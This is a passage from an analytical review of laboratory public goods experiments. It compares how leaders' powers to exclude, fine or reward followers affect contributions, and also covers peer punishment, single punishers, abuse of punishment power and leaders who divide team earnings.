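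Over the first 16 rounds, members of these groups gave an average of 14.2 of their 25 tokens, compared with 13.1 under a fixed leader without power and 20.8 under one who could exclude. The bonus thus raised contributions by about one token over the leader's example alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Contributions also declined over the rounds, which didn't happen under exclusion.

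One weakness of the bonus is that only one follower can receive it, whereas all three can escape exclusion by giving enough. Suppose all three followers give 25 tokens and the leader picks one of them at random for the bonus every round. Each follower has a one-in-three chance of gaining 10 tokens and a two-in-three chance of paying 2, so she gains 2 tokens per round on average. A follower who gives less than the other two never gets the bonus and pays 2 tokens every round, which leaves her 4 tokens worse off. Each token she holds back saves her 0.6, so losing 4 tokens deters her from holding back 6 but not 7. Certain exclusion would deter her from holding back any amount short of all 25.

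Leaders also rewarded less often as the rounds passed. Each follower's chance of a bonus fell by about 0.4 percentage points per round, so the chance that anyone in the group received one fell by roughly 18 points between the first round and the sixteenth. Rivas and Sutter suggest that this is one reason why rewards did worse than exclusion, which leaders used as readily late in the game as early on. Rewards are a continuing expense even when they work, because the leader has to keep paying generous followers, whereas a leader who can exclude doesn't need to act when all three followers are generous.

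Rewarded followers gave 4.4 tokens more in the next round than other members whose groups had contributed the same total. Followers returning from exclusion gave 2.0 more by the same comparison, and Rivas and Sutter conclude that a single reward raises later contributions more than a single exclusion does. That is doubtful, because leaders rewarded followers who were already generous and excluded followers who were not. The regression controls for the group's previous total but not for the follower's own previous contribution, so part of the 4.4 tokens must reflect whom leaders chose to reward.

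Only five of the 19 groups whose leader could reward members kept their leader in the first vote, and nine did in the second. Both shares were smaller than among the groups whose leader could exclude members.

### Six treatments in Aachen

In *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments*, Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann (2018) tested both fines and rewards, with and without a leader. They divided 288 participants at RWTH Aachen University into 72 groups of four, with 12 groups in each of six treatments. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, with an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. In half the treatments, a randomly drawn leader contributed first in every round.

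In the treatments with fines, a leader received 20 extra tokens each round, which she could keep or spend on fining followers. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the follower she chose. Rewards worked the same way, except that each token spent gave the follower 3. Nobody could fine or reward the leader. In the groups without a leader, each of the four members received 5 extra tokens and could use them on any of the others. With fines, this arrangement is called peer punishment.

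| Treatment | Average contribution | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader, no power | 11.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| Leader without power | 9.8 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Every member can fine | 16.9 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| Leader can fine | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Every member can reward | 15.9 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| Leader can reward | 14.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |

The leader's example alone had no measurable effect here. Groups with a leader gave slightly less than the matching groups without one in all three comparisons, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Compared with a leader without power, a leader who could fine raised contributions by 4.0 tokens (20% of the endowment), and a leader who could reward raised them by 4.7 (24%). These estimates are rough because each treatment had only 12 groups. The spreads between groups imply a 95% interval from a decrease of about 1 token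 to an increase of 9 for fines, and from just above zero to an increase of 9 for rewards.

Contributions declined under rewards, as they had in Jena, but not under fines, even though leaders used fines sparingly. On average, a leader spent 1.6 of her 20 extra tokens per round on fines, compared with 10.2 on rewards. In rounds when leaders fined someone, they spent about 6 tokens, so they must have issued fines in only about a quarter of rounds.

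Gürerk and colleagues conclude that a leader's example adds nothing to fines or rewards, but their comparison changes two things at once. In the groups with a leader, one member contributes first and only she can fine, while in the other groups everyone contributes at the same time and everyone can fine. No treatment gave the power to fine to a single member who contributed at the same time as the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a leader with power still needs to set an example, which the Jena experiment also left open.

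### What the group earns

Higher contributions do not help a group much if fines use up most of the gain. Each token a leader spends on a fine destroys 4 tokens, her own and 3 of the follower's. Leaders spent 1.6 tokens per round on fines, which destroyed 6.4 tokens, or 1.6 per member. Higher contributions had brought the average member 2.4. Leaving out the extra tokens from the experimenters, the average member earned about 26.6 tokens per round under a fining leader and 25.9 under a leader without power. Full cooperation would have paid 32, so fines closed about a ninth of the gap. Exclusion closed a little over half of the corresponding gap in Jena.

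Rewards did far better on this measure. The average member earned about 33.8 tokens, again without the extra tokens, which is more than full cooperation alone would yield. But only 2.8 of the 7.9 tokens gained came from higher contributions. The other 5.1 came from the experimenters, who turned each token of reward into three. If nobody tripled the bonuses, a leader who paid them would only move earnings from herself to her followers.

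### How power weakens the example

Followers matched the leader's contributions less closely when she could fine or reward them. The correlation between her contributions and theirs averaged 0.75 in groups whose leader had no power, 0.50 where she could fine and 0.21 where she could reward. In a regression that controls for what the other followers gave in the previous round, one more token from the leader was associated with 0.40 more tokens from a follower if she had no power, 0.24 if she could fine and 0.15 if she could reward. The difference between 0.40 and 0.24 is significant only at the 10% level.

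A likely reason is that followers cared more about what would get them fined or rewarded. When leaders in Aachen decided whom to fine, they put more weight on a follower giving less than the other followers than on her giving less than the leader. A follower who matched the leader could still be fined if the others gave more.

Leaders who could reward followers also set a weaker example. They contributed 13.1 tokens on average while their followers contributed 15.0, although leaders usually contribute more than followers. The leaders may have seen the rewards as their contribution to the group.

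Exclusion may not weaken the example in this way. In Jena, the correlation between leaders' and followers' contributions was 0.76 in the groups with exclusion power and 0.71 in the groups with a bonus. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Aachen, because Rivas and Sutter calculated one correlation for all groups together, which also reflects lasting differences between generous and stingy groups. But leaders in Jena seem to have judged followers mainly by comparing contributions with their own, so a follower could still tell from the leader's contribution how much she had to give to avoid exclusion.

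### A fine from a leader and a fine from a peer

Followers responded much more strongly to a fine from the leader than members of leaderless groups did to a fine from a peer. For each token a leader spent on fining a follower, the follower raised her contribution by 1.17 tokens in the next round, compared with 0.35 tokens in the leaderless groups. Rewards had no significant effect on the next contribution in either kind of group, which is another reason to doubt the large response to bonuses in Jena.

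Gürerk and colleagues suggest that followers accept a fine more readily from someone who took the risk of contributing first. Leaders also chose better whom to fine. Only 3.3% of their fines went to a follower who had contributed more than the leader, compared with 13.3% of fines between peers that went to someone who had contributed more than the punisher. Punishing members who contributed as much as the punisher or more is called antisocial punishment, and it gives them little reason to contribute more.

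Part of the difference may be unrelated to who imposed the fine. People who have just given unusually little tend to give more next time, and followers under a fining leader had more room to increase, since they gave 13.5 tokens on average, compared with 16.9 in the groups with peer punishment. The estimate for leaders is also based on only 90 cases. Still, a threefold difference is large enough that some of it is probably due to who imposed the fine. The difference did not lead to higher contributions overall, perhaps because leaders fined followers so rarely.

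### Which instrument leaders choose

Leaders prefer to start with rewards. In *Motivating Teammates*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009) let 20 randomly drawn leaders in Erfurt choose between fines and rewards before each of three phases of ten rounds. The groups had six members. As before, each token a leader spent changed a follower's earnings by 3. Unlike in the Jena and Aachen experiments, the leader contributed at the same time as everyone else.

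Nineteen of the 20 leaders chose rewards for the first phase. Twelve of them later switched to fines, and three of those twelve then switched back. Fines became more common but were never the majority choice.

| Phase | Leaders choosing rewards | Leaders choosing fines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 |

(The 2018 paper by Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann describes fines as the majority choice in the last phase, but the original counts show otherwise.)

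Leaders seem to have switched from rewards to fines because of free riders rather than low contributions in general. A reward does little to influence a member who gives nothing and doesn't mind missing the bonus. In groups whose leader moved to fines after the first phase, 16.6% of followers' contributions in that phase had been zero, against 4.2% in groups whose leader stayed with rewards. The two sets of groups did not differ significantly in average contributions.

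In the 12 groups that switched from rewards to fines, contributions rose from 9.0 to 11.1 of 20 tokens, with increases in 10 of the groups. The increase was significant only at the 10% level. Some of it is a restart effect, since groups whose leader stayed with rewards also gave more at the start of the second phase. But from the last two rounds of the first phase to the first two rounds of the second, contributions rose by 60% in groups that moved to fines and by only 14% in groups that kept rewards. In the seven groups that had rewards throughout, contributions fell from 10.6 tokens in the second phase to 8.6 in the third.

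The five groups that used fines in both of the last two phases ended with the highest contributions, 14.8 tokens. The three whose leader tried fines and then returned to rewards ended with the lowest, 7.7. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that followers in these three groups had lost trust in their leader. But these groups were already doing badly under fines. Their leaders earned 32.0 tokens per round in the second phase, compared with 47.4 for the leaders who then kept fines. So the leaders may have given up on fines because they weren't working, and the return to rewards may have done little harm itself.

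A leader who thinks only of her own earnings should choose fines over rewards, because she keeps whatever she doesn't spend and a cooperative group needs few fines. In the eight groups that switched from rewards to fines after the first phase, the leader's earnings rose from 35.1 to 41.6 tokens per round, while her followers' earnings fell from 31.5 to 23.1. Most of their loss came from paying fines and no longer receiving rewards. Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton found a similar imbalance in *Team Incentives and Leadership*, where leaders who divided the group's whole output among its members raised effort but kept most of the gain.

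### Why exclusion may have done better than fines

It isn't certain that exclusion worked better than fines. Giving the leader the power to exclude added 31 percentage points in Jena, and giving the leader the power to fine added 20 in Aachen. With so few groups, chance could easily produce that 11-point difference. Compared with having no leader, having one who could exclude added 43 points and having one who could fine added 12. Chance is a less convincing explanation for this wider gap, but the comparison also includes the effect of the leader's example, which seems to have helped in Jena and not in Aachen.

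Fines can work well when every member can impose them. Groups in Aachen with this power gave 84.5% of their endowment, about as much as the groups in Jena gave under a leader who could exclude members. Exclusion can also work without a leader. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that contributions rose to nearly the whole endowment in groups that could expel members by vote.

The size of the available penalty doesn't explain a larger gain from exclusion either. In Aachen, a follower who gave nothing saved 12 tokens compared with giving everything, and the leader could take all 12 away by spending 4. She could do this to all three followers in the same round and still have 8 of her extra tokens left. In Jena, exclusion at best cancelled one follower's gain.

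Leaders in Aachen used little of this power. A follower who gave less than the leader lost an average of 4.7 tokens in fines, enough to deter someone from holding back 7 tokens but not 8. Leaders may have been reluctant to fine because they had to pay for it with money they could otherwise keep, while exclusion was free. The risk of exclusion in Jena also seems to have been too low to deter a selfish follower, so weak enforcement alone can't explain the difference.

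Exclusion has two other advantages that may matter more. A free rider loses more from exclusion when the others contribute more, whereas a fine of a given size doesn't depend on their contributions. Exclusion also removes her from the group. After a fine, she still profits from the others' contributions and may discourage conditional cooperators by giving nothing again.

The experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the gap. Each member in Jena kept the same ID number, so the leader could recognise a follower who gave little round after round. The screens in Aachen listed followers in a new random order each round, so the leader could judge only that round's contributions. The Jena average leaves out the last eight rounds, while the Aachen average covers the whole game.

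The extra money may also have made leaders in Aachen less influential. A leader who could fine received 40 tokens per round in all, twice as much as each follower, and earned 45.8 while followers earned 26.9. Followers may be less willing to match the contribution of someone so much richer. Unequal endowments also seem to have made the power to exclude less effective in the experiment by Levati and colleagues.

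An experiment that let some leaders exclude followers and others fine them, under otherwise identical rules, would remove most of these doubts. Liddell and Kruschke put both sanctions into one game in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, but their participants played with automated partners and had no leader. The study was about how people decide to use each sanction, not which one raises contributions more.

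## Does the power have to sit with one leader?

The power does not have to sit with one leader. Groups in which every member can fine every other member have usually contributed as much as groups with a single punisher, and sometimes much more. Groups that expel members by vote have also reached very high contributions. A single punisher sometimes leaves the group with higher earnings, because less money goes on fines. Single punishers have raised contributions above what peers achieve mainly when they were generous or the members had picked them.

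The usual benchmark is Fehr and Gächter's (2000) experiment on peer punishment. Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Promoting Cooperation*, report that across all the experiment's treatments, players gave about 25% of their endowment when they could not punish each other and 67% when they could. Contributions also stopped declining over the rounds once players could punish.

### What changes when one member decides

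Peer punishment has its own free-rider problem. A fine costs the punisher money but benefits everyone if it makes the free rider contribute, so each member would prefer that somebody else pay for it. If several members fine the same person, they may take far more than is needed to deter free riding. A member with a grudge can also fine someone who contributes generously.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that in a group of four, each of the other three members would sanction a free rider with a probability of 60% and a generous member with a probability of 10%, independently of each other. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

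| Who decides | Chance that a free rider suffers a sanction | Chance that a generous member does |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three can act alone | 94% | 27% |
| One of the three, as leader | 60% | 10% |
| A majority of the three | 65% | 3% |

Peers rarely let a free rider escape, but in 65% of cases two or three of them fine the same person at once. A leader avoids these duplicate fines and makes fewer mistakes, but misses more free riders. If some people always punish and others never do, the 60% figure implies that four groups in ten have a leader who never punishes, and nobody else in the group can punish free riders.

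### One punisher against all of them

Something like this happened in Nosenzo and Sefton's own experiment in Nottingham, where 150 participants played ten rounds in groups of three. Each member had 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a shared fund. A token gave her 3 points if she kept it and gave each of the three members 2 points if she contributed it, so she earned 20 points more by keeping all her tokens than by contributing them all. Each group had another 24 tokens per round for punishment. Under peer punishment, each member held 8, while in other groups the same randomly chosen member held all 24 in every round. Each token used for punishment took 3 points from both the punisher and the target.

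Members gave 43% of their endowment without punishment, 55% with a single punisher and 89% with peer punishment. The difference between peer punishment and a single punisher was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the difference between a single punisher and no punishment was not (p = 0.571).

These punishers were able to raise contributions and could profit from doing so. Taking 21 points from a free rider cost the punisher 7 tokens, or 21 points. If the free rider then gave all 20 tokens in the next round, the punisher earned 40 points from that contribution. In four of the ten groups with a single punisher, members gave everything at least half the time, compared with nine of the ten groups with peer punishment. The other six single-punisher groups looked like groups without any punishment. Nosenzo and Sefton attribute these failures to punishers who used fines badly or never tried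 them.

Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter found the same ranking in *Network architecture, cooperation and punishment in public good experiments* (2012). Members gave 56% of their endowment with peer punishment and 33% when one member held the power throughout, and they also earned more with peer punishment. In Aachen, too, groups with peer punishment gave more than groups with a fining leader, though that difference could be due to chance.

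A single punisher did better in *Constraining free riding in public goods games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt, 2008), which drew a new punisher at random each round. Groups with a single punisher contributed about as much as groups with peer punishment and earned significantly more. Nosenzo and Sefton suggest that rotation explains the better result, because a punisher who never acts can harm the group for only one round. Rotation may be part of the explanation, but a single punisher can match peer punishment without it.

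*Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* (Harrell, 2019) found that groups with a randomly chosen leader, who kept the power to punish throughout the punishment phase, contributed about as much as groups in which every member could punish. At the University of Michigan, 28 groups with a leader and 27 without one, all of four people, played nine rounds without punishment and then nine with it. Contributions in the two kinds of group differed by less than a tenth of a token out of 20, with a 95% interval of about 3 tokens either way. A difference of 15 percentage points is therefore still possible, but a gap as large as the one in Nottingham is unlikely.

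Members of Harrell's leader groups earned about 7.9 tokens more per round than members of peer-punishment groups did for the same contributions. Each token spent on a fine destroyed 4 tokens, so peers must have spent roughly 2 tokens more per member per round on fines than leaders did.

### Is one punisher really cheaper?

Much of that saving may come from leaders having a smaller budget for fines. A leader in Michigan could spend 10 tokens per round on punishment, while four peers could spend 40 between them. Harrell acknowledges that peers could take three times as much from one person as a leader could, and that this may have affected how much each group wasted.

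Fischer, Grechenig and Meier removed this difference in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (2016). They ran 48 groups in Bonn for 30 rounds, each with four contributors and a fifth person, the authority, who received a share of the fund but could not contribute to it. Either the four contributors had 10 punishment points each or the authority had 40. The maximum punishment for any one contributor was the same either way, and the contributors shared the cost of the authority's fines. When everyone saw contributions accurately, the two arrangements did not differ significantly in contributions, punishment or earnings. Contributions were close to the maximum under both, so neither had much room to do better.

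Nosenzo and Sefton also gave the single punisher as much to spend as the peers had together, and peers did better in that comparison. So the experiments that held total punishment power equal don't show that a single punisher saves the group money. A group could perhaps reduce waste without appointing a leader by limiting how much its members can spend on fines.

*Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Grieco, Faillo and Zarri, 2017) compared peer punishment with a single punisher drawn anew each round. Groups of four played 20 rounds in Trento. Members gave an average of 9.0 of 20 tokens with the single punisher and 8.3 with peer punishment. The difference has a rough 95% interval from 3.5 tokens less to 5 tokens more with the single punisher, estimated from the spread between groups. Neither kind of punishment raised contributions significantly above those of groups without punishment.

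| Experiment | Who the single punisher was | Contributions: single punisher against peers | Earnings with the single punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Gorman and colleagues | Random member, new each round | No significant difference | Higher |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Same member throughout | 33% against 56% | Lower |
| Nosenzo and Sefton | Random member, same throughout | 55% against 89% | Varied more between groups |
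| Fischer and colleagues, accurate information | Authority who couldn't contribute | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Grieco and colleagues | Random member, new each round | 45% against 42% | Slightly higher (p = 0.09) |
| Harrell | Random member, same throughout | No significant difference | Higher |

How well a single punisher compares with peers who punish each other depends partly on how well the peers do. Peers in Nottingham achieved nearly full cooperation, so a single punisher could hardly improve on them. Peers in Trento achieved very little, and giving the power to one random member instead did not reduce cooperation.

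### Fines on generous members

Concentrating the power in one person has no consistent effect on antisocial punishment, the punishment of high contributors. In Bonn, contributors fined people who had given more than the group's average, but the authority showed no such pattern. In Aachen, leaders also aimed a smaller share of their fines than peers did at people who had given more than the punisher. But in Nottingham, single punishers fined above-average contributors more often than peers did, and in Trento, 30% of punishment points were antisocial with a single random punisher, compared with 19.5% with peers.

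Nosenzo and Sefton suggest that a single punisher misuses fines because nobody can punish her in return. That can't be the whole explanation, since nobody could punish the authority in Bonn or the leader in Aachen either. The punisher's role in the game may also matter. The random punishers in Nottingham and Trento were ordinary contributors who could keep their tokens and then fine somebody who had contributed. The authority in Bonn could not contribute, so a generous member didn't make her look mean by comparison, which is one explanation Fischer and colleagues consider. The leader in Aachen had to contribute first, and the people she might later fine could see what she contributed.

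Such fines can lower contributions, which the power to punish is meant to raise. High contributors in Nottingham tended to give less after a single punisher had fined them. But in Bonn, the authority's rare fines on above-average contributors made them cut their contributions less than they otherwise would have. They may have taken the fine as a sign that they should give more.

### When the punisher misreads contributions

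In the comparisons so far, everyone saw exactly what each member gave. In other groups, Fischer and colleagues showed each contribution correctly only 75% or 50% of the time, and otherwise replaced it with a random wrong amount. All potential punishers saw the same wrong figure, so asking a second person couldn't correct the error.

Even moderate error makes it hard to punish fairly in a cooperative group. If all four contributors give 20 tokens, any misreading makes a full contributor look like someone who held back. With 75% accuracy, this happens to at least one of them in 68% of rounds, and with 50% accuracy, in 94%. A punisher who acts on every low figure will then fine innocent people in most rounds, but ignoring low figures lets real free riders go unpunished.

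Contributions fell as information became less accurate, whether peers or a single authority did the punishing. With 75% accuracy, peers punished more than the authority did in the first half of the game (p = 0.027), and their groups contributed more in the second half (p = 0.046). The higher contributions didn't clearly make up for the cost of the extra fines. (Fischer and colleagues describe earnings under peer punishment as significantly lower in the first half, but their own test gives p = 0.142.) With 50% accuracy, the two arrangements did not differ significantly. The two differences at 75% are the only ones below the 5% level among 18 tests, and chance would produce about one, so they are weak evidence that peers cope with error better or worse than a single authority. Having a single leader didn't solve the problem of inaccurate information, as her fines became less systematic when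 accuracy fell.

### Giving the power to the right person

In most of these experiments, chance decided who held the power. Results improve when leaders are selected in a way that favours people who contribute. *The Dynamics of Prosocial Leadership* (Harrell and Simpson, 2016) compared prosocial leaders, who cared about others' outcomes, with self-interested leaders, who cared mainly about their own. Prosocial leaders gave more after they gained the sole power to punish, while self-interested leaders gave less, and what leaders gave influenced their followers. Groups with a prosocial leader kept contributions higher than groups with peer punishment did.

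Testing people's motives before appointing them is often impractical. Grieco and colleagues instead gave the power to punish to whoever had contributed most in the current round, drawing lots to break ties. Members of these groups gave 13.3 tokens on average, which was 4.4 more (rough 95% interval 1 to 8) than in groups with a randomly drawn punisher. They earned significantly more than groups with peer punishment, but not more than groups with a random punisher, where less was spent on fines.

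The rule doesn't seem to have worked by selecting people who wanted to serve the group. In another treatment, the highest contributor won the power for four rounds instead of one. The winners gave an average of 18.3 tokens in the qualifying round but 6.0 in the next three, and 45% of all punishment points were antisocial. The group's average contribution fell back to 8.8 tokens, about the same as with a randomly chosen punisher.

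So members seem to have been competing for the power to punish others, and some people will apparently pay a good deal for it. The competition raised contributions only while members could still win that power. They weren't simply trying to escape punishment, because contributions averaged only 7.8 tokens when Grieco and colleagues protected the highest contributor from fines but drew the punisher at random.

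Leaders in Jena behaved differently. They received the power to exclude followers by chance and held it for 16 rounds, yet they kept contributing at least as much as their followers. They had to contribute first in every round, and they shared in the fund, so they would lose the contributions of anyone they excluded. Either condition might have kept them generous, but no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

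### What remains after the leader's power ends

A leader might still be worth having if her group went on cooperating without her supervision. To test this, Harrell ended each session with one more, unannounced contribution decision. The same four people took part, but they could not punish each other or see what anyone gave.

Followers gave more in this final decision if their leader had given more in the last round with punishment. Each extra token from the leader was associated with about 0.48 more tokens from a follower. In groups with peer punishment, Harrell used one randomly chosen member in place of the leader. The corresponding figure was 0.13, which she could not distinguish from zero.

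But a stingy leader left more behind than a generous one did. Followers of a leader who had given nothing gave 5.6 tokens less than people whose randomly picked peer had given nothing. On these estimates, the leader's followers gave more than that peer's companions only if both had given at least 16 of their 20 tokens. At the full 20, the advantage was just 1.4 tokens. (The estimates are imprecise, so the crossing point could be some way from 16.)

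The carry-over probably works through habit. When Harrell controlled for how much followers had contributed while the leader could punish, the leader's generosity no longer predicted how much followers gave afterwards. She notes that followers may have repeated what they had been doing because the final decision was almost identical to the earlier ones. It is still unclear whether the habit would carry over to new people or a different kind of task.

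### Groups that make their own punisher

A group can start with punishment power spread among all its members and let them decide whether to concentrate it. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), groups of five played 20 rounds with a return of 0.3. Each member began with a power of 1, so each token she spent on a fine took one token from its target. From the third round on, members could give any part of their power to others. If one member gave all of hers to a second, the second could take 2 tokens for every token she spent, and the first could no longer fine anyone.

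When nobody could transfer power, contributions started near half the endowment and fell by about 0.28 tokens per round, but they rose slightly when members could transfer it. Members who contributed but didn't like punishing gave power to those who contributed and fined free riders. The most powerful members tended to earn less than the rest of their group, so they don't seem to have collected power for profit.

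To test whether concentrated power was enough by itself, Gross and colleagues copied the transfers from each of these groups onto a new group, whose members had no say in them. Contributions in the new groups declined, and the decline didn't differ significantly from that in groups with fixed, equal power. Earnings developed significantly better where the transfers were voluntary. But copying the transfers both removed the members' consent and gave power to whoever held a given position in the group, regardless of whether that person had ever fined a free rider.

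Selection was probably at least part of the reason. Even with voluntary transfers, contributions rose in only 17 of the 27 groups. The successful and unsuccessful groups had started at similar contribution levels and gave up similar amounts of power for most of the game. But the successful groups increasingly concentrated that power in a member who had reliably fined free riders, while the others passed it around.

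People don't always want a single punisher. Nosenzo and Sefton cite an experiment in which participants, given a choice, preferred peer punishment to having an outsider control punishment for them. The groups in *Building the Leviathan* had a worse alternative to a single punisher, because peer fines were weak and contributions fell without transfers of punishment power. Members could also keep their power or take it back in any round.

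Groups may even settle on a punisher without transferring anything. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, studied this in a game about theft. One of four players could steal half of what each of the other three had. Any one victim could pay to restore all three victims' money, and if a second victim also paid, her payment was wasted.

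If all three victims face the same cost, each has a reason to wait for the others. Let $U$ be what a victim gets back and $K$ the cost of acting. She is indifferent between acting and waiting when the chance that neither of the others acts equals $K/U$. If $K$ is half of $U$, each selfish victim acts about 29% of the time, and in 35% of thefts nobody acts.

Making it slightly cheaper for one victim to reverse a theft helped the group coordinate. When reversing a theft was profitable, the share of thefts that at least one victim reversed rose from 73% to 81%, and the share that exactly one victim reversed rose from 50% to 66%. When reversing a theft cost more than it recovered, the shares rose from 44% to 60% and from 35% to 53%. The victim with the lowest cost did most of the reversing, even when she lost money by doing it. In the second half of the session, thieves whose theft was reversed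 also paid a penalty. Theft was then less common in groups where one victim had a lower cost: 21% against 39% when reversing was profitable, and 41% against 63% when it wasn't.

Diekmann and Przepiorka formed new groups after every round, so the players had no shared history to help them pick a punisher, but a visible difference in the cost of punishing was enough. The result should apply best where one person can do all the punishing needed, as in their game. In a public goods game with several free riders, one willing member may not be able to afford to fine them all.

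### Expulsion without a leader

Expulsion doesn't need a leader either. When Cinyabuguma and colleagues let group members vote one another out, contributions rose to nearly the full endowment, compared with 83% of it under leaders in Jena who could exclude members. The voting groups also made better use of their money than groups without expulsion, even after losing the members they expelled.

The higher figure doesn't prove that a vote works better than a leader, because expulsion by vote was permanent and the voting groups started four times as large. None of these experiments gave a leader and a voting majority the same power to expel under otherwise equal rules, so we don't know which raises contributions more.

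Voting seems to protect generous members well. The groups that Cinyabuguma and colleagues studied expelled only low contributors, as the calculation for a group of four would suggest, because one member with a grudge can't expel anybody unless others share it. But a free rider could stay if too few members are willing to vote against her, particularly if voting costs money. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues also let groups decide by majority vote, and the threat of expulsion raised contributions there too.

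An automatic rule can also decide who is excluded, without a leader or a vote. Croson and colleagues (2015) excluded the lowest contributor in each group after every round, and this threat also increased contributions. Such a rule leaves no room for favouritism or grudges, and no member has to pay to enforce it. But it excludes someone even when everyone gives a lot. In the worked game, shutting out one of four members who all give 25 tokens costs the group 45 tokens in that round.

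Leaders in Jena avoided most of this loss by rarely excluding anyone. But a majority can also vote to expel nobody, and a group could write a rule that applies only to contributions below a fixed amount. A leader's discretion is more useful when no simple threshold separates free riders from people who gave what they could, as with the unequal endowments that Levati and colleagues tested. Members will also find it hardest in those cases to tell whether the leader has used the power fairly.

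## What happens when the leader abuses the power?

A leader can abuse her power and still get high contributions from her followers. In an experiment in Bonn, five in six punishers at least once fined a follower who had contributed more than they had, yet followers gave about 80% of their endowment. The followers bore the cost, because the punishers contributed much less but drew an equal share of the fund. But in other experiments, teams stopped working when their leader kept too much of the earnings, and people shared less when a punisher received a bonus for each fine.

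### Punishers who exempt themselves

Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, divided 384 participants into 96 groups of four, which played 30 rounds with an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.5. In each group, one randomly drawn member could fine the other three throughout the game, and nobody could fine or replace her. After all four had contributed at the same time, the punisher saw each contribution and decided how much to take from each follower. Fines cost her nothing and she couldn't keep unused punishment tokens, so she had no financial reason to hold back.

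Hoeft and Mill count it as abuse when a punisher fines a follower who contributed more than she did. If she gives 5 tokens and fines a follower who gave 18, the abuse amounts to 13 tokens. Most punishers (83%) did this at least once, and in three of the four treatments, those who did it at all did it in more than half of the rounds. Punishers gave 9.4 tokens on average and followers gave 16.2. Before fines, the average punisher therefore earned 39.6 tokens per round, almost the 40 she would have earned under full cooperation, while followers earned 32.8.

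The fines worked even though they often came from someone who gave less. Followers gave substantially more after a fine, and slightly less when they had escaped one. What the punisher herself gave made hardly any difference to them, even when they could see it. (She didn't contribute first, so they could respond to her example only in the next round.)

The abuse generally grew as the game went on, which suggests that punishers weren't just trying to raise everybody's contributions. A punisher who fines a contribution of 15 because she wants everybody to give 20, and who plans to give 20 herself once the others do, might not deserve to be called abusive, but her behaviour should change after the early rounds. Participants also didn't think that the work of monitoring the others entitled a punisher to give less. In a separate study of the same game, Hoeft and colleagues found that punishers,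 followers and outsiders all considered it inappropriate for a punisher to contribute less than the others.

About as many punishers gave everything as gave nothing, and these were the two largest groups. A punisher who cared only about money would have given nothing and fined anyone who gave less than everything. The leaders in Aachen, who had to contribute first and pay to fine others, rarely fined anyone who had given more than they had.

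### Letting followers see what the punisher gives

Hoeft and Mill varied the punisher's power and how much followers could see. A punisher with 30 tokens could take 10 from each follower, the amount a follower gained by giving nothing instead of everything. With 120 tokens, she could eliminate all three followers' earnings. In half the groups, followers saw each member's contribution. In the other half, they saw only the total, so the punisher could hide a low contribution of her own.

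| Punisher's tokens | What followers saw | Punishers who ever abused | Average abuse, in tokens | Punisher gave | Followers gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Total only | 88% | 7.2 | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| 30 | Each contribution | 83% | 5.8 | 9.5 | 16.6 |
| 120 | Total only | 83% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 |
| 120 | Each contribution | 79% | 4.0 | 12.3 | 16.9 |

Visibility reduced abuse among punishers with 120 tokens (p = 0.011), but had no significant effect among those with 30 (p = 0.39). Hoeft and Mill had expected the opposite because they thought more powerful people would care less about how they looked. They suggest that people with great power may see it as a responsibility, while people with less power feel threatened when others watch them.

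I would not need that explanation if the effect of visibility were the same in both cases, and it may well be.

Visibility lowered average abuse by 4.5 tokens among the stronger punishers and by 1.5 among the weaker ones. The difference between these two effects could be zero, since its rough 95% interval, based on the variation between groups, runs from −1.7 to 7.7 tokens. Averaged over both levels of power, visibility reduced abuse by about 3 tokens, with an interval of 0.6 to 5.4.

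The changes over time fit Hoeft and Mill's reading better. Among punishers with 120 tokens, abuse grew by about 0.17 tokens per round when followers saw only the total, and hardly at all when they saw each contribution. But the statistical model allows groups to differ in their average abuse but not in their trend, which probably makes the trends look more certain than they are. Hoeft and Mill also conclude that visibility did harm among weaker punishers, because abuse grew slightly faster with it. That result is significant only at the 10% level, and average abuse in those groups was lower with visibility.

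Visibility helped even though followers could do almost nothing with what they learned. They could contribute less, but this would hurt the whole group and invite fines. The punishers presumably cared what followers thought of them, or felt worse about giving little when followers could see it.

Making actions public can also increase abuse. Hoeft and Mill cite an experiment by Khadjavi and colleagues (2017) in which an official embezzled more from a common fund when the actions of all groups were public. In that treatment, the official also learned more about the other players and may have taken money to punish low contributors.

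### Leaders who divide the team's earnings

Followers in Bonn had little choice but to put up with an abusive punisher. Those in an experiment by van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton (2008), in *Hierarchy, Opportunism in Teams*, could protect themselves by not working. At Tilburg University, 80 students formed 20 teams of four for 15 rounds. In each round, every member either worked for the team or kept 120 points for herself. If $n$ members worked, the team produced

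$$Q = 60\,n^2$$

points, so one worker produced 60 and four produced 960. Ten teams always divided this output equally. In the other ten, a randomly chosen leader saw who had worked and divided the output as she liked. She could keep all of it.

With equal shares, a member earns 240 points if all four work, but 255 if she alone doesn't. A leader can remove this temptation by giving nothing to members who don't work. But then followers will work only if they trust the leader to pay them.

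Most leaders earned that trust. Teams with a leader had an average of 3.03 members working, compared with 1.75 in teams with equal shares, and team earnings rose from 584 to 798 points per round (p = 0.031). Leaders gave an average of 187 points to other members who worked and 3 points to those who didn't. Leaders earned 239 points per round and their followers 186, compared with 146 for members of teams with equal shares. Leaders therefore took about 43% of the gain, but their followers also seem to have been better off (p = 0.089).

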